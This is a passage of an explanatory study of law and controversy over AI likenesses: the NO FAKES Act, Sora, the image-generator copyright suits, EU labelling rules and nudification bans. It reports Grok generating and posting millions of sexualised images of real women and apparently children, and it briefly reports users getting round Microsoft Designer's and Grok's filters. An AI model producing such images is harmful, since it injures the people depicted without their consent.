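| Company other than an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per tool |
| Online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per tool |
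| Online service that did not | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per tool |

Courts could add punitive damages for wilful violations, and a losing defendant would pay the winner's legal fees.

### A committee vote and a blocked bill

The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. In *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), the RIAA, the record labels' trade body, looked forward to the bill becoming law within the year. However, Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that four senators, Alex Padilla, Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, voiced concerns, mostly about free speech.

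On 30 September Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's leading sponsors, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), relaying Politico, reports that he asked whether the AI images that President Trump posts, or satire like The Onion's, could violate the bill's rules. Chris Coons, the lead sponsor, replied that this was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz also pointed to his own law against publishing sexual images without consent, whether real or AI-generated. He therefore treats fake pornography as a settled wrong and the general copying of faces as an open question, and Congress has so far done the same.

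The NO FAKES Act was still before Congress on 21 November, when Bryan Lourd, head of the talent agency CAA, called for its passage (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). The House Judiciary Committee had not acted on its version when the consultancy Cogent Strategies published *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, which notes that Congress has often attached intellectual property bills to spending laws at the end of the year. If the bill does not pass by early January 2027, when this Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

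The bill has been delayed despite having powerful supporters. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, lists the three major record companies, the film studios' association, SAG-AFTRA, YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI among the bill's supporters. Most of these organisations either own something worth licensing or would benefit from a single national rule with a clear procedure for avoiding liability.

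### Would it silence parody?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, is among the bill's main opponents. Mullin (2026) argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that it would make lawful speech easier to suppress. Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that it would add a layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real harm to privacy. The sponsors answer that the bill expressly exempts satire and that, as the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn explains in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, the 2026 version lets users contest a removal.

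The exemption would protect a satirist in court, but most disputes would end at the platform, where the procedure favours the person complaining. A complaint needs an electronic signature and a statement of good faith. The satirist's reply needs a handwritten signature witnessed by a notary, a statement under penalty of perjury, and agreement to face a lawsuit in federal court. Even then the platform may leave the video down, and if it does restore it, it must wait at least 14 days, by which time a topical joke would be stale.

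Under the bill, anyone who knowingly sends a false notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider in good faith whether an exemption applies counts as knowing. That should deter a studio with lawyers more than an angry individual. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a video is not a digital replica would owe only actual damages, but this protection does not cover one that reasonably takes a realistic replica for parody. Because a platform risks money only by leaving a video up, a cautious one will usually take it down. NetChoice, a technology industry group, made the same prediction to Roll Call. The sponsors could remove much of the objection, without weakening the right itself, by equalising the two forms and extending the platforms' protection to parody.

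In the summer of 2025, Denmark's government proposed a bill that would use copyright law to give everyone, famous or not, the right to object when somebody shared a realistic digital imitation of their face or voice without consent. The right would last until 50 years after death, with no need for renewal. Satire, parody and social criticism would be exempt unless the imitation amounted to seriously harmful misinformation. The bill had no equivalent of the American table of fixed sums and relied on removal and ordinary compensation, so platforms would have less reason to rush to delete a doubtful video. However, a person who suffered distress but no financial loss from a copy might recover very little.

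### Opt-in, opt-out and the dead

OpenAI's app Sora, released on 30 September 2025, generated short, realistic videos from written descriptions and had different consent rules for living people and fictional characters. The rule for living people was opt-in. They could appear in other users' videos only after recording themselves in the app, and they could choose who was allowed to use the copy, withdraw permission later and delete videos they disliked. For film and cartoon characters, OpenAI began with something close to an opt-out rule, under which a studio had to ask for its characters to be left alone. The app soon filled with famous cartoon characters, the studios protested, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders control closer to the opt-in rule for people.

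The opt-in rule for living people worked better, but copies of the actor Bryan Cranston still appeared without his consent. On 20 October OpenAI, SAG-AFTRA, Cranston and several talent agencies, including CAA, issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret, backed the NO FAKES Act and said it had strengthened its safeguards. Cranston had a union and an agent to take up his case within three weeks of the launch.

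OpenAI had not required consent for historical figures. Users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and Zelda Williams, the daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, publicly begged people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. OpenAI paused depictions of King after his estate complained, and said that representatives of recently deceased public figures could ask it to exclude those figures. Users still needed a living person's consent, but the opt-out rule gave the company immediate use of dead people's likenesses and left the work of objecting to families who might never have heard of the app.

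The NO FAKES Act would give the dead an opt-in right, exercised by their heirs. The right would last ten years after death. Heirs could renew it every five years, up to 70 years after death, if they showed that the voice or likeness was still in authorised public use. The committee added that having an old record or film available is enough to count as such use, so the heirs of almost any star could renew easily. Elvis Presley died in 1977, so his heirs could in principle hold the right until 2047.

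No clause makes heirs follow the dead person's wishes, so they can sell uses the person would have refused as well as block ones the person would have hated. The usual defence is that heirs already control letters, unpublished manuscripts and copyrights on the same terms, and that otherwise strangers would decide. That is a fair reason to prefer heirs to strangers, but it does not explain why a right that Coons described as protecting "what makes us us" should outlive the person by up to 70 years, or why it should last longest for people whose records still sell.

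### Who can afford to refuse?

Consent means little if an actor who refuses loses the job. Stars can strike out a clause, but an unknown actor who refuses to be scanned may lose the part to someone who agrees. Critics of the 2023 agreement said that it let studios make consent a condition of employment. The union replied that consent to a specific, described use, at a set rate of pay, is much better than the open-ended permission actors had been signing, and that no actor could have negotiated it alone.

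British actors have been bargaining over the same point. Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their 'digital replicas'* (2026) reports a deal under which producers get permission for one project at a time instead of "blanket consent". The union, Equity, recommended the deal to the nearly 8,000 members who can vote in a ballot closing on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). Consent for each project doesn't remove the pressure to sign, but it limits what a person gives away by signing.

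Under the NO FAKES Act, a label with an exclusive recording contract could sue over a copy of its artist without the artist's involvement. That helps when the label and the artist want the same thing. But the label could also sue fans whom a singer was happy to let play with her voice, if she had never formally authorised them.

People with no union, label or agent would gain something from the bill. The right belongs to everyone, a removal notice costs nothing, and the prospect of recovering legal fees might persuade a lawyer to take a small case. An app with terms like Zao's could claim a user's face for ten years at most, rather than forever. But people without representation would have to find copies themselves, and no one would negotiate a price for them. The entertainment industry's version of consent depends on having a face worth paying for. For most people, the right would be useful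 mainly for getting copies taken down.

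## Why was image generation accepted despite the dispute over artists' work?

An illustrator whose drawings helped train an image generator has a harder time objecting than an actor whose face appears in a digital replica, because the generator's pictures rarely match any one of her drawings. Companies trained the generators on billions of pictures from the web and asked hardly any of the people who had made them. Many illustrators were furious and some went to court, but within about eighteen months photo editors and chatbots had image generation built in.

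### How a sentence becomes a picture

The image generators of 2022 were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, software mixes a captioned picture x₀ with random noise ε to give x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε, where a runs from 1 (the clean picture) to 0 (pure noise). A neural network predicts the noise from x, a and the caption c, and training adjusts the network to minimise the average squared error ‖ε − prediction(x, a, c)‖² over a vast number of examples. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and a user's description, then removes a little of the predicted noise at each of a few dozen steps. The description guides every step because the network has learned which shapes and colours tend to go with which words. Stable Diffusion, the best-known free model, does this on a compressed version of the picture. An autoencoder, the kind of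 network behind early face-swaps, then expands the result to full size.

Some users put artists' names in their prompts. Adding "Greg Rutkowski" produced something like the dragons and battles that Rutkowski, a Polish illustrator, paints for fantasy games. In September 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that his name had appeared in about 93,000 Stable Diffusion prompts, compared with about 2,000 for Picasso's.

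### A waiting list and a download

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, ran it on its own servers and put users on a waiting list for access. It had removed explicit pictures from the training data, and its filters blocked requests for sexual, violent or political images. OpenAI could also close the accounts of people who misused the service.

Stable Diffusion came out that August with far fewer restrictions. *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a High Court copyright judgment in London, gives a detailed history. Researchers in Munich and Heidelberg did the underlying work, and Stability AI, a British start-up, provided the computing power to train the model. On 22 August they released it as an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters, run it on a good home computer and alter it. Stability spoke of "democratizing image generation". By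 mid-October people had downloaded the model more than 200,000 times, and a paid version on Stability's website had 1.5 million users.

Some of them soon began teaching the model new styles. That autumn an engineering student in Canada retrained it on 32 pictures by Hollie Mengert, an American illustrator, and posted the result for others to use. Mengert told the technology writer Andy Baio that nobody had asked her, and that she couldn't have agreed anyway because clients such as Disney owned some of the characters. The student, whom Baio also interviewed, thought people would accept such models in time.

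OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September, five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. It credited better safety filters, though a free competitor must have made the list harder to justify. The public had not used the roughly four months that OpenAI's caution gave it to ask whether it wanted image generators at all.

### Tool, theft or slop

People described image generation in at least five ways, and each description called for a different response.

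| Description | Who mostly used it | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A creative tool for everyone | AI companies, hobbyists | Wide access and few limits |
| Theft from artists | Illustrators, photographers, picture agencies | Permission and payment |
| A threat to jobs | Concept artists, unions | Limits on replacing people |
| A source of fakes | Journalists, legislators | Labels and detection |
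| "Slop", meaning cheap, low-quality filler | Social media users, fans of games and comics | Less of it, or none |

David Holz, the founder of the image generator Midjourney, defended it in a 2022 interview quoted by Chen and O'Brien (2025) in *Disney and Universal sue AI firm Midjourney for copyright infringement*. He asked why software should not learn from other people's pictures when human artists do, and called Midjourney "kind of like a search engine". The two comparisons don't fit together well. A search engine leads people to the original picture, while Midjourney gives them a substitute without crediting the artists whose work it learned from. The comparison with human artists also leaves out scale, because a student who imitates an illustrator becomes one more competitor after years of practice, while a generator can serve everyone who might have hired the illustrator.

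There is some evidence that image generators reduced demand for artists' work. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, found that postings for graphic design and 3D modelling on a large freelancing website fell by about 17%, relative to manual work, in the year after image generators appeared. Freelancing websites offer small, quick jobs, so the effect on staff artists may have been smaller.

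The dispute reached a wide audience at the end of August 2022, when Jason Allen won the $300 first prize for digital art by emerging artists at the Colorado State Fair. His picture showed robed figures in a vast baroque hall. He had made it with the image generator Midjourney, and had written "via Midjourney" on the entry. The judges did not know what that meant, but said later that they would have given him the prize anyway. Allen told the New York Times that art was dead and that humans had lost. Illustrators on Twitter tended to agree, and accused him of cheating. He said the picture had taken him 80 hours. The US Copyright Office later refused to register it because he would not disclaim the parts that Midjourney had made.

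### How bans turned into deals

Art communities reacted first, with Newgrounds, Fur Affinity and several other sites banning or heavily restricting AI pictures in the weeks around Allen's win. Getty Images, which licenses photographs to newspapers and advertisers, banned them from its library in September 2022 over copyright fears.

The commercial bans didn't last. In October, Getty's rival Shutterstock said it would sell pictures made with DALL-E and set up a fund to pay contributors whose work had helped to train it. Adobe's picture library began accepting AI images in December if sellers labelled them. Getty sued Stability AI in January 2023, and the same year launched its own generator, trained on its licensed stock pictures. It still objected to Stability's generator because Stability had trained it on pictures without paying for them.

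Illustrators had less bargaining power because they had less to sell. In December 2022, members of ArtStation, a website where film and game studios look for artists, filled its front page with copies of a picture that read "No to AI generated images". ArtStation took some of them down and declined to ban AI work. Instead, it offered members a "NoAI" tag to tell AI companies not to train on their pictures. Companies could ignore the tag, and artists who objected to training had to say so themselves. The month before, DeviantArt, another art website, had released an image generator and at first assumed that members agreed to let AI companies train on their work, but it reversed that policy within a day.

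Pinch and Bijker would call this a redefinition of the problem. The protesters had asked whether such software should exist, and the companies responded with tags, labels and payments, which assumed that it would. Many illustrators never accepted this redefinition. But companies could negotiate payments and courts could award them, while neither was likely to abolish image generation, especially after Stable Diffusion had spread to so many home computers.

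### A menu item

In May 2023 Adobe added Generative Fill to a test version of Photoshop. A user selects part of a photograph and types a few words, and the software paints in what they describe. It appeared alongside commands that had removed blemishes and filled gaps for years. Microsoft also added an image generator to Bing, OpenAI added one to ChatGPT, and Apple added one to the iPhone. People who objected to "AI art" now had to say whether they also objected to a photographer using it to extend a strip of sky.

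Adobe told customers that the model behind Generative Fill was safe for commercial use because it had trained the model on its own picture library and on works out of copyright. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training pictures were AI-generated, some with Midjourney, one of the models that artists were suing over.

By the time OpenAI released a much better image generator in ChatGPT in March 2025, most people who tried it did not object to the technology. They turned wedding photographs, pets and old memes into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese company that made *Spirited Away*. OpenAI's Sam Altman changed his profile picture to one in that style. An OpenAI executive said that 130 million users had made more than 700 million pictures in about a week.

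Critics circulated a 2016 clip of Hayao Miyazaki, Ghibli's co-founder, calling an AI animation of a crawling, zombie-like figure "an insult to life itself". He was not talking about anything like ChatGPT. OpenAI's rules barred requests for the style of a living artist but permitted "broader studio styles", so users couldn't ask for Miyazaki's style but could ask for that of the studio he co-founded, whose look he largely created. The following October, a Japanese trade group that counts Ghibli among its members asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' work without permission.

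Complaints about slop grew as the pictures multiplied, and the American dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025. Pinterest responded with a setting that shows users fewer AI pictures. Some communities still refuse them outright. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its developers had used AI images in development. But that ban only covers which games can compete for those awards.

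### What artists and the public think

Many Americans still have doubts about AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults in June 2025 and found that 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expected an improvement. Three-quarters said it was very or extremely important to be able to tell whether a picture, video or text came from AI or a person, but about half had little or no confidence that they could.

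Adobe's 2025 survey of more than 16,000 "creators" in eight countries found that 86% used generative AI and that about seven in ten worried about companies training on their work without permission. Adobe sells generative AI tools, and its creators include people who make videos for social media, so the 86% is weak evidence about illustrators. In a survey that Britain's Association of Illustrators ran the same year, about a third of respondents said they had lost work to AI. People who have lost work have more reason to answer such a survey, so the true share may be lower, but even half of it would be a lot of illustrators.

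Dislike on this scale has not led to a serious attempt to stop image generation. Judged by the signs of closure set out for the bicycle and its successors, its legitimacy is settled, since the software has everyday names, platforms accept its output on conditions, and legislators regulate it as a product. People still dispute whether companies needed permission for the pictures they trained on, whether anyone can own a style, and who should be paid.

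### What the courts have and have not decided

Three American illustrators, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, brought the first class action against image generators in January 2023. Their complaint wrongly called Stable Diffusion a "collage tool", though the software doesn't paste pieces of pictures together. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims and later let an amended version go ahead. The defendants in *Andersen v. Stability AI* are now Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, whose staff helped to design Stable Diffusion. The case has no trial date, and PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that Orrick will hear the main arguments on 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after the suit began.

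The companies' main defence is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without consent. They need it because training software has to download, and so copy, each picture it learns from. Courts ask, among other things, whether the new use serves a different purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. An illustrator loses little from any single AI picture but may lose a great deal from millions of them, and in 2025 two federal judges disagreed, in cases about books, over whether that kind of harm counts. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research service on material from its competitor Westlaw, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges said theirs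 was not a generative AI case, so illustrators can cite the decision but cannot count on courts applying it to image generators.

Getty's case in London came to trial in June 2025 and settled less than either side had hoped. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about copied outputs, since Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. Its remaining copyright argument was that the model itself was an "infringing copy", because making it in Britain would have broken British law. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this because Stable Diffusion does not store or reproduce the photographs. She found that some early versions had infringed Getty's trade marks by producing pictures with its watermark, but called those findings "extremely limited in scope" (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs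 Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*).

Getty had accepted that Stable Diffusion contains no copies of its training images, which is nearly true. In 2023 researchers led by Nicholas Carlini generated 175 million pictures from the captions of the model's most duplicated training images and found about 100 near-copies. Getty's appeal, which reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, is about whether a model that contains no copies can still be an "infringing copy". The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates that the appeal will leave much undecided, including whether training is lawful.

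Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed. They mostly avoided the illustrators' complaint about training and concentrated on pictures of recognisable characters such as Darth Vader, Elsa and the Minions. *The Hollywood Characters That Could Break Midjourney’s AI Magic Spell*, an essay on the case, suggests that the studios left training largely alone because it was too late to stop. Their lawyer told the court that they "do not seek to stop AI technology or even shut down Midjourney's business", according to Videomaker's *Midjourney says studios train their own AI on copyrighted work*. They want Midjourney to stop copying their films and characters. This is strong evidence that the argument over whether image generators should exist is over, because the studios are the most powerful opponents one has faced.

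Midjourney replies that users, not the company, are responsible for what they make. It also points out that dozens of its subscribers have Disney and Universal email addresses, as Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025) reports. In July 2026 it asked the judge to make the studios reveal how they train their own AI, arguing that unlicensed training is an industry custom. This argument does more to embarrass the studios than to help Midjourney's legal case, because a custom does not make copying lawful and the judge had already limited such requests to products that the studios offer the public.

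PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order of 29 September requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the pictures and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models. Someone at the company must swear that nothing is missing. Illustrators have wanted this kind of disclosure since 2022. Midjourney's motion to dismiss the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement was still pending.

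In December 2025, six months after suing Midjourney, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for Sora and to invest $1 billion in the company. The plan collapsed when OpenAI gave up Sora a few months later. An individual illustrator has no characters of comparable value to license, and a generator usually copies her style, which copyright does not protect. AI companies have relied on this limit in court. When EVOX Productions sued over some 104,000 car photographs, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt answered that the generated pictures copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Even if artists won completely on training data, Rutkowski's imitators might therefore still be free to use a model that had learned his style from licensed imitations. The NO FAKES Act would not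 help him either, since it covers voices and faces.

### A mark that only machines can read

Journalists and legislators worried more about deception than about illustrators. In March 2023 a Midjourney picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket fooled many people, and that May a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved share prices. The usual remedy for deception is to label the images, which costs AI companies much less than paying artists would.

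Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer image generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect. They can attach a signed record to the file, which may be lost when somebody takes a screenshot, or hide a faint pattern in the pixels, which survives more editing. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must also disclose that it is one, though the rule is lighter for obvious art and satire. Companies with generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

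The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced voluntary guidance on how to comply with the marking and labelling rules. One of the code's stated aims is to "promote the uptake" of trustworthy AI, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The code's drafters plainly regarded image generators as products that people should be able to trust and buy.

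Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a company can fully obey the marking rule while someone who receives the picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark, because it is invisible and most people have no detector. The criticism is fair, and the three-quarters of Americans who told Pew they wanted to be able to tell when something was made by AI would probably agree. The mark also does nothing for illustrators, since it records that a machine made the picture but not whose pictures the machine learned from. The AI Act addresses that question separately and less strictly, by requiring makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and respect copyright owners' opt-outs.

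On the day the marking rule began to apply to the older generators, the EU also began to enforce a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The fines for violating the ban are more than twice as high as those for violating the marking rule.

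## How did AI that undresses people in photographs come to be banned as a tool?

The EU's new ban on sexual fakes applies to the companies that supply the software as well as to the people who use it. The platforms that banned fake pornography in 2018 restricted only what users posted. Between then and the EU ban, legislators first punished people for sharing such images, then for making them, and then targeted the software. Each step followed cases that the earlier rules did not cover.

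### An app that lasted four days

A nudification tool is software that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The first to become widely known, DeepNude, went on sale on 23 June 2019. The free version covered its images with a large watermark, while the $50 version only stamped "FAKE" in a corner, where anyone could crop it out. DeepNude used pix2pix, a 2017 algorithm from the University of California, Berkeley, that learns from examples to turn one kind of picture into another. Its developer, who called himself Alberto, told Samantha Cole of Motherboard that he had trained it on more than 10,000 pictures of naked women. When Cole gave it a picture of a man, it produced an image of him with a vulva.

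Cole's article appeared on 26 June, and Alberto withdrew DeepNude the next day, saying that people were too likely to misuse it and that the world was not ready. Face-swapping hobbyists had defended their software by pointing to its other uses. DeepNude had only one use, so Alberto could not make that defence, and hardly anyone defended him on other grounds.

Withdrawing DeepNude achieved little. Ajder and colleagues found that the developers sold it in July to an anonymous buyer for $30,000, and copies were already circulating. By the summer of 2020, users of a similar tool on the messaging service Telegram had publicly shared fakes of about 104,000 women, according to Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity. Graphika, a social network analysis company, counted 24 million visitors to 34 nudification providers in September 2023. Newer tools use diffusion models to paint a body over the clothes,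 much as Photoshop's Generative Fill paints in a missing strip of sky. The software invents the body, but the face and usually the setting come from the original photograph.

### Classmates and a pop star

In September 2023 more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo, some as young as 11, learned that boys they knew had made fake nudes of them with an app. A court later gave 15 minors a year's probation. In October 2023 boys did much the same to girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, and to Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas. Berry's family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove the pictures, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, 15% of high-school students said they knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

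The rules of r/deepfakes had protected private people but not famous women. Nudification apps needed only one ordinary photograph, so a classmate was as easy to target as an actress. Legislators found a 14-year-old girl a more persuasive witness than a film star, since nobody could suggest that she had sought publicity or that the picture was satire.

Sexual fakes of a star still drew the most attention. In January 2024 fakes of Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post got 47 million views before the company suspended the account, about 17 hours after the picture went up. X then blocked searches for her name for a couple of days. 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members had got around the filters of Microsoft Designer, a free image generator. People had therefore used a mainstream product to make the most notorious fakes so far, but Microsoft tightened its filters and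 most people still associated the problem with disreputable apps.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024. The sites had together received more than 200 million visits in six months. California's unfair competition law allowed him to sue businesses whose practices broke other laws, including those on intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The operators' advertising made his case easier. One operator invited customers to "imagine wasting time taking her out on dates" when they could use its product instead. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000.

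### The Take It Down Act

Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent. It covers "digital forgeries", meaning computer-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. If the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors also have to prove that the person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting, that the picture is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The act also makes it a crime to threaten to publish such an image, but it does not criminalize making a fake and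 keeping it, or supplying the software.

The Take It Down Act gave websites and apps that mainly carry users' content until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal of an image. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces these rules and can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. It has sent companies warning letters and opened a website for complaints, and its *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026) announces a December information session for librarians. The Justice Department enforces the criminal part of the act. The first conviction came in April 2026, when an Ohio man who had harassed women with AI-made sexual images pleaded guilty.

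Free-speech groups objected mainly to the Take It Down Act's removal duty. So did the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which has campaigned for years for laws against this kind of abuse and supported the criminal part. The duty lacks the criminal offence's exception for matters of public concern. A complainant has to sign the request, identify the image and state in good faith that it is non-consensual. The act sets no penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no right of reply, and a platform that deletes a lawful picture in good faith is not liable. By contrast, the NO FAKES Act would penalise knowingly false notices and give users some way to contest a removal. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the Take It Down Act himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

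Deleting a fake nude does almost no harm to public debate, so the danger lies in complaints about other material, such as newsworthy photographs or consensual adult content. Congress could have punished false complaints without delaying honest ones, and its failure to do so is hard to defend. The 48-hour rule may also be too slow for the worst cases, since X could have obeyed it while tens of millions of people looked at the fake images of Taylor Swift.

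### The pictures nobody shared

In 2024 a group of women in the Minneapolis area discovered that a man they knew had used a nudification site to make fake sexual images of more than 80 women from their social media pictures. CNBC reported that he seemed not to have shared the images, so he had apparently committed no crime. The women had no post to ask a platform to remove, but they knew he could publish the images at any time.

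Some countries responded by making it a crime to create the image. Sharing an intimate fake without consent had been an offence in England and Wales since January 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to create one or ask someone else to, and the government brought that offence into force in February 2026. In September 2024, after an outcry over Telegram groups that traded fakes of students, South Korea made it a crime even to possess or watch sexual deepfakes.

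A law against making such images addresses the Minnesota women's complaint in principle, but the police will rarely learn of an image that one man keeps on his phone. Even if they catch him, the site stays open to its other customers. The women therefore asked their legislators to act against the site.

### Grok on X

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X, which belonged to the same company. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok. Users began replying to women's photographs, asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or take off their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly beneath the originals.

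The researcher Genevieve Oh, whose figures Bloomberg published, studied Grok's output over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She found about 6,700 undressed or sexually suggestive images an hour, while five leading websites for such material averaged 79. The New York Times estimated that Grok had posted 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised ones in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. These counts include people in swimwear or underwear as well as nudes, and the campaign group did not check which pictures started from a photograph of a real person. Grok must therefore have undressed fewer women without their consent than the headlines suggested, though the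 number was clearly very large.

On 9 January X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office replied that this merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X said the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user. But BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), citing Politico, reported that the changes did not apply to Grok's built-in assistant.

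Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, California's attorney general began one into xAI two days later, and the European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January. French prosecutors, who were already investigating X, searched its Paris offices in February.

### Why one chatbot mattered more than the apps

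Before Grok, legislators could think of nudification as the business of a few rogue apps with anonymous owners and advertisements that made their purpose obvious. Banning software built to undress people seemed an easy remedy that would leave other software alone. But Grok came from a famous company, and its edit button could also change a background or remove a stranger from a holiday picture. Nobody had to go looking for it. The women's photographs were already on X, as were many people who knew them, and a single reply was enough to make a fake and publish it.

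Grok also combined roles that had been separate on r/deepfakes, where a user made the video and Reddit hosted it. On X, a user typed a request, and xAI's software made the picture and posted it from xAI's account on xAI's site. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which is similar to the argument Midjourney makes about Disney's characters. xAI has acted on this position by suing users who, it alleges, got round Grok's blocks. But users could not publish these pictures through Grok unless the software made them, and the restrictions of 14 January showed that xAI could block the requests.

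Almost everyone had already accepted that the pictures were wrong. Grok reopened the argument over who had to prevent them, because it was no longer clear that this was the job of the person who made them.

### Britain and Minnesota

On 18 December 2025, days before X added the button, Britain had announced plans to criminalise creating or supplying nudification tools, meaning AI tools that let users seemingly remove someone's clothes. The government was targeting apps like DeepNude, and it put the measure into the criminal justice bill that Parliament passed in 2026. In January Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked whether the ban would cover a multi-purpose tool such as Grok. For general chatbots the government has relied more on other laws, including the offence of creating such an image and the duties that Ofcom enforces on platforms. A narrow ban doesn't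 threaten makers of ordinary photo editors, but on its own it would have missed the largest producer of such images.

Minnesota chose a much wider rule. Its bill, HF 1606, dated from February 2025, well before the Grok scandal, and passed the state Senate by 65 votes to none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minnesota Senate adopted Bill prohibiting access to nudification technology (HF 1606)*. The governor signed it on 7 May 2026. The Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology* says that whoever owns or controls a website, app or program "must not allow a user to access, download or use" it to nudify a picture. The law also bans advertising such a service and lets the person in the picture sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the penalty as $500,000 per violation. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*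 describes the law as a shift from prohibiting harmful conduct to targeting the technology behind it.

The Minnesota law exempts software that needs substantial technical or artistic skill from a human who controls the result, according to the official summary by Davis and Pampuch (2026), *Nudification technology*. It therefore treats a Photoshopped fake differently from an AI one, which Reddit's 2018 rule did not. The law regulates suppliers, and nudification sites sell ease of use. Senator Erin Maye Quade, quoted in FOX 9's *Nudification becomes illegal for websites, apps in Minnesota on Aug. 1*, complained of companies that let predators victimise people "with the click of a button".

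xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. According to Cortright (2026), in *xAI Argues Minnesota’s Ban on ‘Nudification’ Violates the First Amendment*, the company calls it an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The American Civil Liberties Union's Minnesota branch, which might have been expected to side with the speech claim, had backed the bill (ACLU of Minnesota's *HF 1606* (2026)).

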